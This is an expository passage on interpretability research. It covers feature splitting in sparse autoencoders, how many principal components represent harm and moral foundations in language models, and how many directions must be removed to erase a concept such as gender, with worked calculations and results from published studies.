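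The same reasoning gives a test for a single split. Suppose deception and money each appear in 10% of texts. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can add a third latent for texts with both, such as those about financial fraud, and switch the other two off on those texts. Let $p_{AB}$ be the share of texts with both, and let $H(p)$ be the average number of bits needed to say whether something with probability $p$ has occurred. The two options cost

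$$H(p_A) + H(p_B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$$

| Texts with both | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no correlation) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The third latent always lowers L0, so an SAE that minimises L0 will add it if there is room. But it shortens the description only if deception and money occur together at least two and a half times as often as they would by chance.

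Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the approach on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error but different sizes. The widest and sparsest SAE learned latents that looked like whole digits, while the densest learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits, which is probably how a person would divide up the digits.

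The test can identify composites that arise only because they reduce the sparsity penalty, but its result depends on the text. Financial fraud might qualify for a latent on a sample of news reports but not on a sample of novels, even though the language model is the same. A model could also use the concepts of deception and money separately even where they usually occur together.

### Training that discourages splitting

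If splitting comes partly from the training objective, a different objective should reduce it on the same language model. Matryoshka SAEs and cross-sample regularisation provide two tests of this.

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers used nested sizes from 2,048 to 65,536 latents and required each dictionary to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

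$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary has a harm latent and only the outer one has a weapons latent, and the activation for a text about weapons is $h + w$. The inner dictionary's squared error is 1 if the harm latent fires, since only $w$ is missing, and 2 if it stays off. Absorption still saves $0.59\lambda$ in sparsity penalty, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error.

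Cross-sample regularisation instead penalises similar latents for sharing a concept between them. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, compare each latent $i$ with the latent $j$ whose decoder direction is most similar, and add a penalty proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_j\|_2\big)$$

where $Z_i$ lists the strengths of latent $i$ over a batch of tokens and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative.

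Suppose a concept occurs on 100 tokens in a batch, always at strength 1. If one latent represents it, the part in brackets is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If two latents represent it on 50 tokens each, the part in brackets is $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$. An ordinary sparsity penalty would be the same in both cases, because it is computed separately for each token.

Both groups tested their methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, using Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test. The Matryoshka researchers' results below are for an L0 of 40. Jin and colleagues' results are for an L0 of 100, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. The standard SAE in both studies fixes the average number of active latents instead of penalising activity.

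| Training method | Absorption rate (L0 of 40) | Latents per letter (L0 of 40) | Absorption rate (L0 of 100) | Latents per letter (L0 of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.49 | 3 | 0.19 | 1.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.07 |
| Cross-sample regularisation | not tested | not tested | 0.07 | 1.04 |

At an L0 of 40, changing only the training method, from standard to Matryoshka, cut the number of latents per letter from three to one. The language model was the same, so the extra latents came from the training. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance than the standard one (70% compared with 72%). Its latents also had less in common with each other. In a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka decoder directions and 55% for a standard SAE.

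The standard method gave about three latents per letter in one study and 1.1 in the other. The studies used different L0 values and training text, so choices like these can change the count nearly threefold. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the penalty had little splitting to remove, and the difference between 1.10 and 1.04 latents per letter is within the variation between runs. Their evidence that the penalty reduces absorption is much stronger.

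Neither method necessarily finds the model's own features. In models trained only on chess or Othello, researchers know which properties of the board matter, and Matryoshka SAEs recovered them no better than other designs. Hedging is also likely to affect the inner dictionaries, because they are small. For example, a harm latent in an inner dictionary would probably include part of the weapons direction.

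Jin and colleagues caution that their penalty may suppress distinct features if their directions are moderately similar. Deception and manipulation could be such a pair. For first letters, we know that "starts with S" is one property, so fewer latents are clearly better. We don't know the right number for deception, and a method designed to merge similar latents will tend to produce fewer of them whether or not the model distinguishes what they represent.

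### Many latents in few dimensions

Even if every latent matched something real in the model, the number of latents would not be the number of dimensions. The dimension of a set of latents is the number of independent directions needed to build all their decoder directions. For $n$ latents in an activation space of $m$ dimensions,

$$\text{dimension} \leq \min(n, m)$$

Four perpendicular latents reach this limit and span four dimensions. The 24 latents on the circle span only two, because they all lie in one plane.

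Splitting can even lower the dimension. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the six atomic latents span six dimensions, but the nine combined latents span only five. Each combination includes exactly one colour and one shape, so any sum of them has equal total amounts of colour and shape, which removes one dimension. Similarly, in the example of deceiver, victim and motive, the 15 atomic latents span 15 dimensions and the 125 combined latents span 13.

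Small errors in a trained SAE hide such patterns. Suppose each of the 24 latents on the circle tilts slightly out of the plane in its own direction, so that 1% of its squared length lies outside the plane. The latents then span 24 dimensions, but two principal components still account for about 99% of the variance. The effective rank is 2 if the threshold is 95% of the variance, and much higher if it is 99.9%.

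## How many principal components do harm and morality have?

Researchers who call harm or morality low-dimensional usually mean that a few principal components account for most of the variance in some set of vectors. The number depends heavily on which vectors they use. Published counts range from 1, for a set of harm detectors, to 119, for the activations of 150 prompts about harm.

### How the count works

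Take a set of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$. The first principal component is the direction $u$ of length 1 that makes $\sum_i (v_i \cdot u)^2$ as large as possible. The second is the direction perpendicular to the first that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If component $k$ captures a share $p_k$ of the total, the effective rank at a threshold $\tau$ is the smallest whole number $R$ for which

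$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_R \geq \tau$$

Researchers often subtract the average vector from every vector first, a step called centring. The components then describe how the vectors differ from their average. Centred vectors add up to zero, so each one can be calculated from the others, and $n$ of them can have at most $n - 1$ components.

The first component can fail to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, as it does for the four requests used earlier to compare a probe with a difference in means. After centring, their activations are (1, 3) for making a bomb, (1, −1) for stealing a password, (−1, 1) for making soap and (−1, −3) for resetting a password. The first component points along (0.23, 0.97) and holds 87% of the variance, so the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 80% and 2 at 90%. This component mostly separates chemistry from computing, so making soap gets a higher reading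 (0.74) than stealing a password (−0.74), even though the first coordinate of the activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly.

In studies of harm and morality, the vectors may be raw activations (as in this example), contrast vectors, or the weights of several linear probes. A contrast vector is the activation for an example of the concept minus the activation for a counterpart.

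### Raw activations

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied how people disagree about harmful requests to an AI. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). They also ran the prompts through Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and averaged each prompt's activations at the final layer. The first 42 principal components of these averages explained 64% of the variance, and the first 119 explained 95%.

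A set of 150 prompts can have at most 149 principal components. If each had explained an equal share of the variance, reaching 95% would have taken 142, so 119 is not far from the most the data allowed. Li and colleagues also chose the prompts to be varied. They had a language model write more than 62,000, then used a search algorithm to select 150 that covered many kinds of action, effect and value, with no more than two variants of the same original request. A larger or more varied set would probably have needed more components.

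The count therefore describes everything that distinguishes the prompts, including their subject, length and wording. To see how much of this concerned harm, the researchers used the components to predict people's harm ratings. The first 42 explained 34% of the variation in the ratings. Given all 119, the regression kept 70 and explained 39%, though some of that fit may be chance, since 70 predictors is a lot for 150 prompts. Describing the activations takes 119 components, but the best linear prediction of harm from them uses a single direction, because the regression adds the 70 components together with fixed weights and the weighted sum is itself a direction.

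*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: harmful refusals, which correctly reject dangerous requests, and over-refusals, which mistakenly reject harmless ones, such as a request to analyse the sentiment of a sentence about killing. Over-refusals consistently needed more principal components than harmful refusals to explain 80% of the variance among their activations.

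The number of examples cannot explain this difference, because there were fewer over-refusals (48) than harmful refusals (the paper gives a total of 75, although its counts for each task add up to 104), so the maximum possible number of components was lower for over-refusals. But the result does not show that over-refusal itself is represented in more dimensions. If the model marked every over-refusal by adding the same vector to its activation, centring would remove that vector, and the components would describe only how the refused requests differ from each other. In the middle layers of this model, activations grouped mainly by task, and over-refusals lay close to answered requests from the same task. Much of the variance among over-refusals could therefore come from the tasks and texts.

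### The "moral direction" of 2021

Contrast vectors avoid some of this by subtracting what an example and its counterpart have in common. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied the idea to gender in word embeddings, vectors that each represent a single word. They took the differences between paired words, such as "she" and "he", and found that one component explained most of the variance.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a similar direction for right and wrong. Few actions have a natural moral opposite, so the researchers could not form pairs. They instead chose sets of positive, neutral and negative actions, such as helping and stealing, and turned each action into questions such as "Should I lie?". For each action, they averaged the vectors that BERT, an early language model from Google, produced for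 the different wordings, then computed the principal components of these averages. Their calculation drew on the work on gender, but it used vectors for whole actions instead of contrast vectors.

The first component explained 25.64% of the variance, and Schramowski and colleagues called it the moral direction. They used it to score any phrase from −1 to 1, with "kill people" at −1. The scores correlated strongly with the judgements of students and workers recruited online. The other leading components had little to do with right and wrong. With a different sentence encoder, the first component explained only 12.11% of the variance and the second 7.86%, and the researchers found no clear single direction.

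Neither set of vectors is close to one-dimensional by the effective-rank formula. No later component can explain more variance than the first, so reaching 95% of the variance takes at least four components for BERT and at least twelve for the other encoder. The researchers accepted a single direction because it predicted moral judgements well. Their choice of actions also helped make this direction the first component. They chose the actions using earlier work that had ranked actions from very negative to very positive, and including the extremes of a scale tends to increase the variance along it. If they had sampled ordinary actions, most of them morally neutral, the first component would probably have been about something else.

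Maskey and colleagues give a clearer example with contrast vectors in a study of refusal. For each of several tasks, they computed a harmful-refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on answered harmless prompts from the average on refused harmful ones. One direction captured 79.7% of this set, so harmful refusals look similar across tasks. The set's effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 75% and at least 2 at 80%.

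### Fifty-five probes for harm

Shah and colleagues applied the formula to the weights of their 55 harm probes. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the probes on the output of each layer's attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Each probe had twenty prompts, including ten harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They held back a tenth of the data for testing, or about two prompts' worth of text per probe. Average test accuracy was 0.90.

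At a threshold of 95%, the 55 weight vectors had an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank fell to 1 only at lower thresholds.

The probes were so alike that they may have learned little about individual categories. The researchers listed the ten words that most strongly triggered each of some of the probes. The lists for the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine words, including "the", "spokesman", "Halifax" and "precise". The researchers also clustered the weight vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader harm groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement averaged 0.0003 and never exceeded 0.072.

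They then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe for the same category. The new probes had an average accuracy of 0.87, only slightly lower than before. Their weights were also similar to each other, but less so than those of the first probes. The first component held at least 84% but less than 95% of the variance in every layer. Each new direction is perpendicular to the one it replaced, so a probe can read each kind of harm from at least two perpendicular directions. The effective rank of 1 doesn't count the second direction because it describes only the first set of probes, and training returns one vector per category.

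Removing directions while the model generated text had little effect on its behaviour. The researchers did this at five layers and gave Llama 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test:

| Directions removed | Safe answers | Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% |
| First component only | 91% | 60% |
| All 55 probe directions | 91% | 51% |

Shah and colleagues take the similar results for one direction and for all 55 as support for a low rank. But the improvement is only two answers in a hundred, which could be due to chance, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many directions matter. They suggest that removing all 55 changed so little because harm has further dimensions that their probes missed.

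Steering along the first component had a much larger effect. At the best setting, every answer on JailbreakBench was safe. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, which automatically finds prompts that defeat a model's safety training, from 94% to 50% in Llama. In Qwen, the attack succeeded every time with or without steering.

### Six probes for moral foundations

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a similar method on morality and got a very different result. She trained a probe for each of six moral foundations, the five that Yu and colleagues used plus Liberty. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2 that had not been trained to follow instructions. The study also used a larger, 7-billion-parameter version and OLMoE, which has a different design.

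Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing. A language model wrote the pairs, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. The probes were almost perfectly accurate from the first layer, although the test sets were too small to measure their accuracy precisely.

The study rescaled the six weight vectors to length 1, centred them and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. The count was 5 in every layer of all three models. Reblitz-Richardson points out that six centred vectors can have at most 5 components, and that six random directions also give 5. The six probes for OLMo-2 1B gave 5 even before the model had learned anything, when their accuracy was no better than guessing.

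The angles between the directions are more informative. In the layers where the directions were most reliable, the average cosine similarity was about 0.26 (an angle of 75 degrees). At layer 7, the similarity between pairs ranged from 0.19 for Care and Authority to 0.33 for Loyalty and Authority, the two foundations that Yu and colleagues could hardly separate.

For comparison, the study trained six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense, grammatical correctness and sentiment, using the same number of matched pairs. The average cosine between them was only 0.013, so the moral directions share something that the non-moral ones do not. This may be emotion rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson proposes testing this with probes for emotional sentences without moral content.

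The shared part developed early in training. The average cosine rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The number of components stayed at 5 throughout.

The study also tested dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony, so Care conflicts with Authority. The study used 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and matched each dilemma with a neutral sentence. For each pair, it trained a dilemma probe and measured the share of the probe's squared length that lay in the plane of the two foundation directions. This share averaged 11.8% at the best layer for each pair, compared with 4.4% for planes of two foundations not involved in the dilemmas.

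The direction for a Care–Authority dilemma is therefore related to the Care and Authority directions, but they explain only about 12% of it. Adding the other four foundations explained little more. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the rest as a representation of the conflict itself. Some of it may just reflect style, since the dilemmas were short stories and the foundation sentences were plain statements. The results for individual dilemmas are also imprecise because each probe had only about four test examples.

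Early experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model suggest that the directions affect its behaviour. Removing a foundation's direction changed how the model continued texts about that foundation, and adding the direction had a larger effect at greater strengths. But the experiments did not include random directions for comparison, so removing or adding any direction might cause the same changes.

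### How similar must vectors be to have rank 1?

A short calculation shows how far apart the two sets of probes are. Suppose there are $K$ vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$ of length 1, and every pair has the same cosine similarity $r$. Let $s$ be their sum. Each vector overlaps with itself by 1 and with each of the other $K - 1$ vectors by $r$, so

$$w_i \cdot s = 1 + (K-1)r, \qquad \|s\|^2 = K\big(1 + (K-1)r\big)$$

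When $r$ is positive, the first component (without centring) points along $s$. The share of each vector's squared length that lies along it is

$$\frac{(w_i \cdot s)^2}{\|s\|^2} = \frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

This is the same for every vector, so it is also the first component's share of the total. Each of the other $K - 1$ components accounts for $(1 - r)/K$ of the total.

For six vectors with a cosine of 0.26, the first component's share is 38%. Reblitz-Richardson compared the formula with three sets of real probes, and the measured share was within one percentage point of the prediction each time. The share is another way of stating the average cosine, so the two figures are not separate evidence.

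An effective rank of 1 at 95% requires an average cosine of about 0.95 (an angle of 18 degrees) for 55 vectors and 0.94 for six, so the difference in the number of probes does not explain why only one set has a rank of 1. With an average cosine of 0.26, 55 harm probes would have had a first component of only 27%.

These figures are approximate for the harm probes, because Shah and colleagues did not rescale the weights to equal length. The cosine also varies between pairs in real sets. Still, the harm probes must have been close to parallel, while the moral ones were closer to perpendicular.

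The effective rank is also very sensitive near the threshold. With 55 vectors and a threshold of 95%, a pairwise cosine of 0.95 gives a rank of 1, but 0.94 gives 10 and 0.90 gives 28, even though the vectors would look almost the same in all three cases. A rank of 1 means that the first component passed the threshold, and a rank of 28 could describe a set that narrowly missed it. The first component's share better indicates how similar the vectors are.

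### The effect of centring

Shah and colleagues did not centre their vectors, while Reblitz-Richardson did. If all pairs have the same cosine, centring removes the part that the vectors share and leaves $K - 1$ equal components, whatever the value of $r$. The two methods can therefore give opposite answers for the same vectors:

| Vectors | Not centred, 95% threshold | Centred, 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
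| 6 with a cosine of 0.26 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 with a cosine of 0.95 | 1 | 5 |
| 55 with a cosine of 0.26 | 52 | 49 |
| 55 with a cosine of 0.95 | 1 | 49 |

The centred count in this table depends only on the number of vectors. Six moral directions could lie within 18 degrees of each other and still have five centred components. A count of 5 therefore can't by itself rule out a collapse of the six foundations into a single moral detector, although Reblitz-Richardson says it does. The average cosine of 0.26 does rule out such a collapse.

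Centring is still useful because the centred count shows how many independent ways the probes differ from their average, whereas the uncentred count shows whether they have a strong common direction. For the 55 harm probes, the centred count might be far below 49 if the categories differed along a few clear lines, such as violence versus fraud. A count close to 49 could mean that the differences are mostly noise, which would fit the probes' failure to form meaningful clusters.

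Principal components of contrast vectors have the same problem. Reblitz-Richardson subtracted each neutral sentence's activation from that of its moral partner and took the first component of the 32 differences for each foundation. It explained only 8% to 11% of the variance and had a cosine similarity of at most 0.26 with the probe's direction. Centring such differences removes their average, which is the difference in means, so the first component describes how the pairs vary rather than the direction they share.

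### Could ten safe prompts make the harm probes parallel?

The harm probes may be nearly parallel because the model represents all harm in much the same way. But their shared baseline could also make them more alike. Shah and colleagues compared all 55 harm categories with the same ten safe Alpaca prompts, while each moral sentence had its own neutral counterpart.

Differences in means show how a common baseline can do this. Let $h_k$ be the average activation for category $k$ and $s_0$ the average for the safe prompts, so that the direction for category $k$ is $h_k - s_0$. Suppose the categories have nothing in common, so that all the averages are perpendicular to each other, and each has length 1. For two categories $j$ and $k$,

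$$\cos\theta = \frac{(h_j - s_0)\cdot(h_k - s_0)}{\|h_j - s_0\|\,\|h_k - s_0\|} = \frac{\|s_0\|^2}{2} = 0.5$$

Completely unrelated categories would have a cosine of 0.5, because every direction includes the same $-s_0$. With 55 categories, the first component would explain 51% of the variance.

Reblitz-Richardson observed almost the same value. The average cosine between non-moral probes was 0.013 when they had matched partners, and 0.53 when the study instead compared six non-moral concepts with a single set of 40 neutral statements. Changing the comparison sentences thus changed the angles more than replacing non-moral concepts with moral ones did.

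A cosine of 0.95 requires more than a common baseline. If each direction is the sum of a shared part and a perpendicular part specific to its category, the cosine is the shared part's fraction of the squared length. For a cosine of 0.95, the shared part's squared length must be 19 times that of the specific part. In the example above, the baseline contributes only 1/19 of the shared part's squared length, so the other 18/19 must come from something that the harmful prompts have in common.

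The 55 probes may all be detecting harm, but they may instead be detecting style, because all the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another. Every probe could separate the two sets by the same features of wording, unrelated to harm. Each probe also had only ten harmful prompts from which to learn anything specific to its category.

The probes' performance on other data suggests that they learned some of each. The researchers combined all 55 into one detector and tested it on 100 harmful prompts from the HarmBench test and 100 school maths problems. Average accuracy fell to 0.65, although in the middle layers of Llama the detector recognised many of the harmful prompts. It also wrongly gave a score of 0.85 to a sentence about a weather report that warned of a "severe threat of thunderstorms".

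There is independent evidence that the shared part includes something real. Steering along the first component made Llama's answers safer, which a direction for writing style alone probably would not do. The harmful-refusal directions that Maskey and colleagues found in the same model were also similar across tasks. If there were between five and twelve of these directions, all of equal length, a first component of 79.7% implies an average cosine of 0.75 to 0.78. Some of this similarity may come from the harmless examples in the comparison.

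No experiment has isolated the effect of the ten safe prompts on the harm probes, so this explanation is an inference. The two studies differ in several other ways. Llama had been trained to refuse harmful requests, while the OLMo models had not. Learning to respond to all harmful requests in the same way could have made their representations more similar. One study probed individual tokens in the attention output, and the other averaged over whole sentences. The harm categories were kinds of request, while the foundations were kinds of moral concern.

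Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the harm study in two ways. First, they could pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one in the same style, such as "How do I make a bomb?" with "How do I make soap?". If the average cosine stayed near 0.95, the low rank would reflect how Llama represents harm. Second, they could train 55 probes for harmless subjects, such as gardening and chess, against the same ten Alpaca prompts. If the weights of these probes also had a rank of 1, the original result would be little evidence about how Llama represents harm.

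### What the list of categories decides

Each probe study takes its categories from an existing list. The 55 kinds of harm come from a safety dataset and include "tax planning" alongside weapons and racial hatred. The six foundations come from Moral Foundations Theory, which began with five. Another theory, morality-as-cooperation, has seven moral domains. If the vectors are centred and their cosines are roughly equal, five foundations would give 4 principal components, six would give 5, and seven domains would give 6, so a researcher could seem to confirm any of the three lists.

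Adding dilemmas would raise the count again. At layer 13, the 15 dilemma directions had an average cosine of about 0.24. If all pairs were equally similar, the same rule would give them 13 components, although each dilemma involves only two of the same six foundations.

Li and colleagues described their 150 prompts using 16 types of harmful action, 7 types of effect and 39 categories of value, while participants gave each prompt a single harm rating. Neither the single scale nor the 39 categories tests whether harm is one quantity or many, although each fits one of those views.

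Methods that do not use labels give little support to the lists. When Reblitz-Richardson let an algorithm group the moral sentences by their activations, agreement with the foundations was at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. Probes can find directions for the six foundations, but the sentences do not fall into six natural groups. Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that Care, Fairness and Liberty should be closer to each other than to Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity, but the angles showed no sign of this. However, there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

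If models represented morality only as perceived harm, as the harm-based rival to Moral Foundations Theory would suggest, the six foundation directions should be nearly parallel. The measured cosine of 0.26 is evidence against this if the measurements are accurate. Random error makes parallel directions look less alike. If each measured direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, and the errors were independent, truly parallel directions would have a measured cosine of 0.64. The errors would have to be much larger to reduce it to 0.26.

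One replication suggests that the errors could be that large. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions from 30 short moral scenarios, five per foundation, that psychologists had written and tested. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the new direction for each foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original one. By the same method, directions for different foundations within the original data had an average cosine of 0.41. Directions for the same foundation from different texts were thus less similar than directions for different foundations from the same texts. Five scenarios are too few for a precise direction, so noise may explain much of this. A useful check would be whether the Care direction from one dataset is closer to the other dataset's Care direction than to its Fairness direction.

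Even accurate directions would not settle the dispute in psychology. A model could have separate directions for betrayal and cruelty because people use different words for them, even if people condemn betrayal only because they see it as harmful. The harm probes cannot settle it either, because every category they covered was a kind of harm. A fairer test would train probes for harm and for each foundation on the same model, with matched neutral sentences throughout. It would include cases such as disloyalty with no obvious victim, and measure how much of each foundation's direction lies along the harm direction.

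## How many directions must be removed to erase a concept?

Knowing how many dimensions a set of probes spans is not enough to determine how many directions must be removed from an activation to make the concept unreadable. Most research on removal concerns gender bias, for which published counts range from one direction to 300. Much of that range comes from how each method chooses its directions.

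### The gender direction of 2016

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, derived a gender direction from ten gendered word pairs in a 300-dimensional word embedding trained on Google News. The difference vectors for these pairs were not parallel, partly because many words have other meanings (officials can "grandfather" a regulation). They used the first principal component as the gender direction $g$, but noted that gender could occupy more than one dimension.

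To debias the embedding, they set the reading along $g$ to zero for every word that ought to be gender-neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the vector to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

They knew that gender could also affect the similarity between words indirectly. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

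Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this indirect bias survived debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to group them into two clusters by position alone. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% of the time after. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but its neighbours still included "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

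Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was 98.25% accurate on the original vectors and 88.88% accurate on the debiased ones. This classifier could draw curved boundaries, so the evidence that a linear classifier would work comes from the clusters instead. The k-means algorithm that produced them assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, which divides the space with a flat boundary. Some linear classifier could therefore still sort the 1,000 words with at least 92.5% accuracy after Bolukbasi and colleagues' direction was removed.

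### Thirty-five rounds of deletion

If one direction chosen by hand is too few, a researcher can let the data choose more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Project the classifier's weight vector $w$ out of every word vector, replacing $x$ with $x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$.
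3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

They tested it on GloVe, another word embedding with 300 dimensions. They labelled 7,500 words as male-biased, 7,500 as female-biased and 7,500 as neutral, based on each word's position along the line from "she" to "he". A linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly at first, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing.

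Ten rounds already brought accuracy down to 54.4%. When the researchers instead deleted the differences within ten gendered pairs, accuracy fell only to 80.7%. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions.

A linear classifier for three classes has three weight vectors, so each round can delete up to three directions. Thirty-five rounds could therefore have deleted as many as 105 of the 300 dimensions.

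The researchers used even more classifiers on a set of about 393,000 short biographies, where the task was to predict a person's profession without relying on gender. They used 100 when each biography was represented by its word counts, 150 for summed word vectors, and 300 for BERT activations. With BERT, the deletions cut the accuracy of the profession predictions from 80.9% to 75.2%, so they probably removed a good deal of other information along with gender.

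### One direction after all

Two years later, several of the same researchers found that a single direction was enough. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, framed erasure as a game:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta\cdot P x_n\big)$$

Here $x_n$ is a vector, $y_n$ is its gender label, and $\ell$ is the loss of a linear classifier with weights $\theta$. The projection $P$ deletes $k$ directions, where $k$ is fixed in advance. One player adjusts the classifier to predict gender as well as possible, while the other adjusts the projection to make this as hard as possible. Their method for solving the game is called R-LACE.

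R-LACE with $k = 1$ cut accuracy to almost 50% on the male-biased and female-biased GloVe words from the INLP study. INLP had not reached that level after deleting 20 dimensions. Deleting either one or ten of the leading principal components of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs made no significant difference.

These figures don't necessarily conflict with the earlier 54.4% after ten rounds, because those rounds used three classes and could delete up to 30 dimensions in total. The 2022 comparison used two classes, so each round deleted one dimension.

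The researchers repeated the comparison on the biographies, after reducing BERT's activations to 300 dimensions:

| Directions deleted | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| 1, chosen by INLP | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 100, chosen by INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| 1, chosen by R-LACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| (always guessing the most common answer) | 53.5% | 30.0% |

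Removing one well-chosen direction hid gender as well as removing a hundred and did far less damage to the profession predictions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, reached a similar result with less computation. They removed only the direction between the class means, which hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer words' nearest neighbours.

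The labels on the GloVe words came from the line between "she" and "he", but deleting that direction does not erase them, because other directions are correlated with it. Suppose a perpendicular direction, for sport as opposed to housework, has a correlation of 0.6 with the he–she direction across the vocabulary. Words that lie two standard deviations towards "he" will then lie, on average, 1.2 standard deviations towards sport. Deleting the he–she direction does not remove this second difference. The line between the average female-biased word and the average male-biased word points along (2, 1.2), and deleting that direction instead makes the two averages coincide.

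### Why the difference in means is enough

The four requests used earlier to compare a probe with a difference in means show the same effect. The probe pointed along (1, 0), and the difference in means was (2, 2). Deleting the probe's direction leaves only the second number, which is 4 for making a bomb, 0 for stealing a password, 2 for making soap and −2 for resetting a password. A threshold of 3 on that number still classifies three of the four requests correctly.

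Deleting the difference in means instead leaves only the first number minus the second. This is −3 for both the bomb and the soap, and 1 for both password requests. Each harmful request has the same value as a harmless one, so no classifier of any kind can tell them apart.

*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, proves that activations are linearly guarded, meaning no linear classifier can use them to predict the concept better than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

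A linear classifier computes a score $b + Wx$, so its average score over a class with mean $\mu_j$ is $b + W\mu_j$. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score. If every class has the same mean $\mu$, the classifier therefore does no better than always outputting $b + W\mu$, which is a constant guess. Conversely, if two means differ, a classifier can beat the constant guess by putting a small weight on the difference between them.

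The number of directions follows from this. Let $z_j$ be 1 for inputs in class $j$ and 0 for all others, let $p_j$ be the share of inputs in class $j$, and let $\mu$ be the overall mean. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z_j) = p_j\,(\mu_j - \mu)$$

With $k$ classes there are $k$ of these vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $\Sigma_{xz}$. A linear edit guards the label if and only if it sends every column to zero, so the number of directions it must delete is the rank of the matrix. Like centred vectors, the columns add up to zero, so at most $k - 1$ of them can be independent. For activations with $m$ dimensions,

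$$\text{erasure rank} = \mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_{xz}) \leq \min(m,\ k-1)$$

For any yes-or-no label, the erasure rank is 1 if the two class means differ and 0 otherwise. Belrose and colleagues also erased 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT by removing 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 directions, but linear classifiers could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

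A label's rank can be lower than the limit. On the clock face used earlier, the four quarters of the hour are four classes, so the rank could be as high as 3. But the class means lie in one plane, so the rank is 2.

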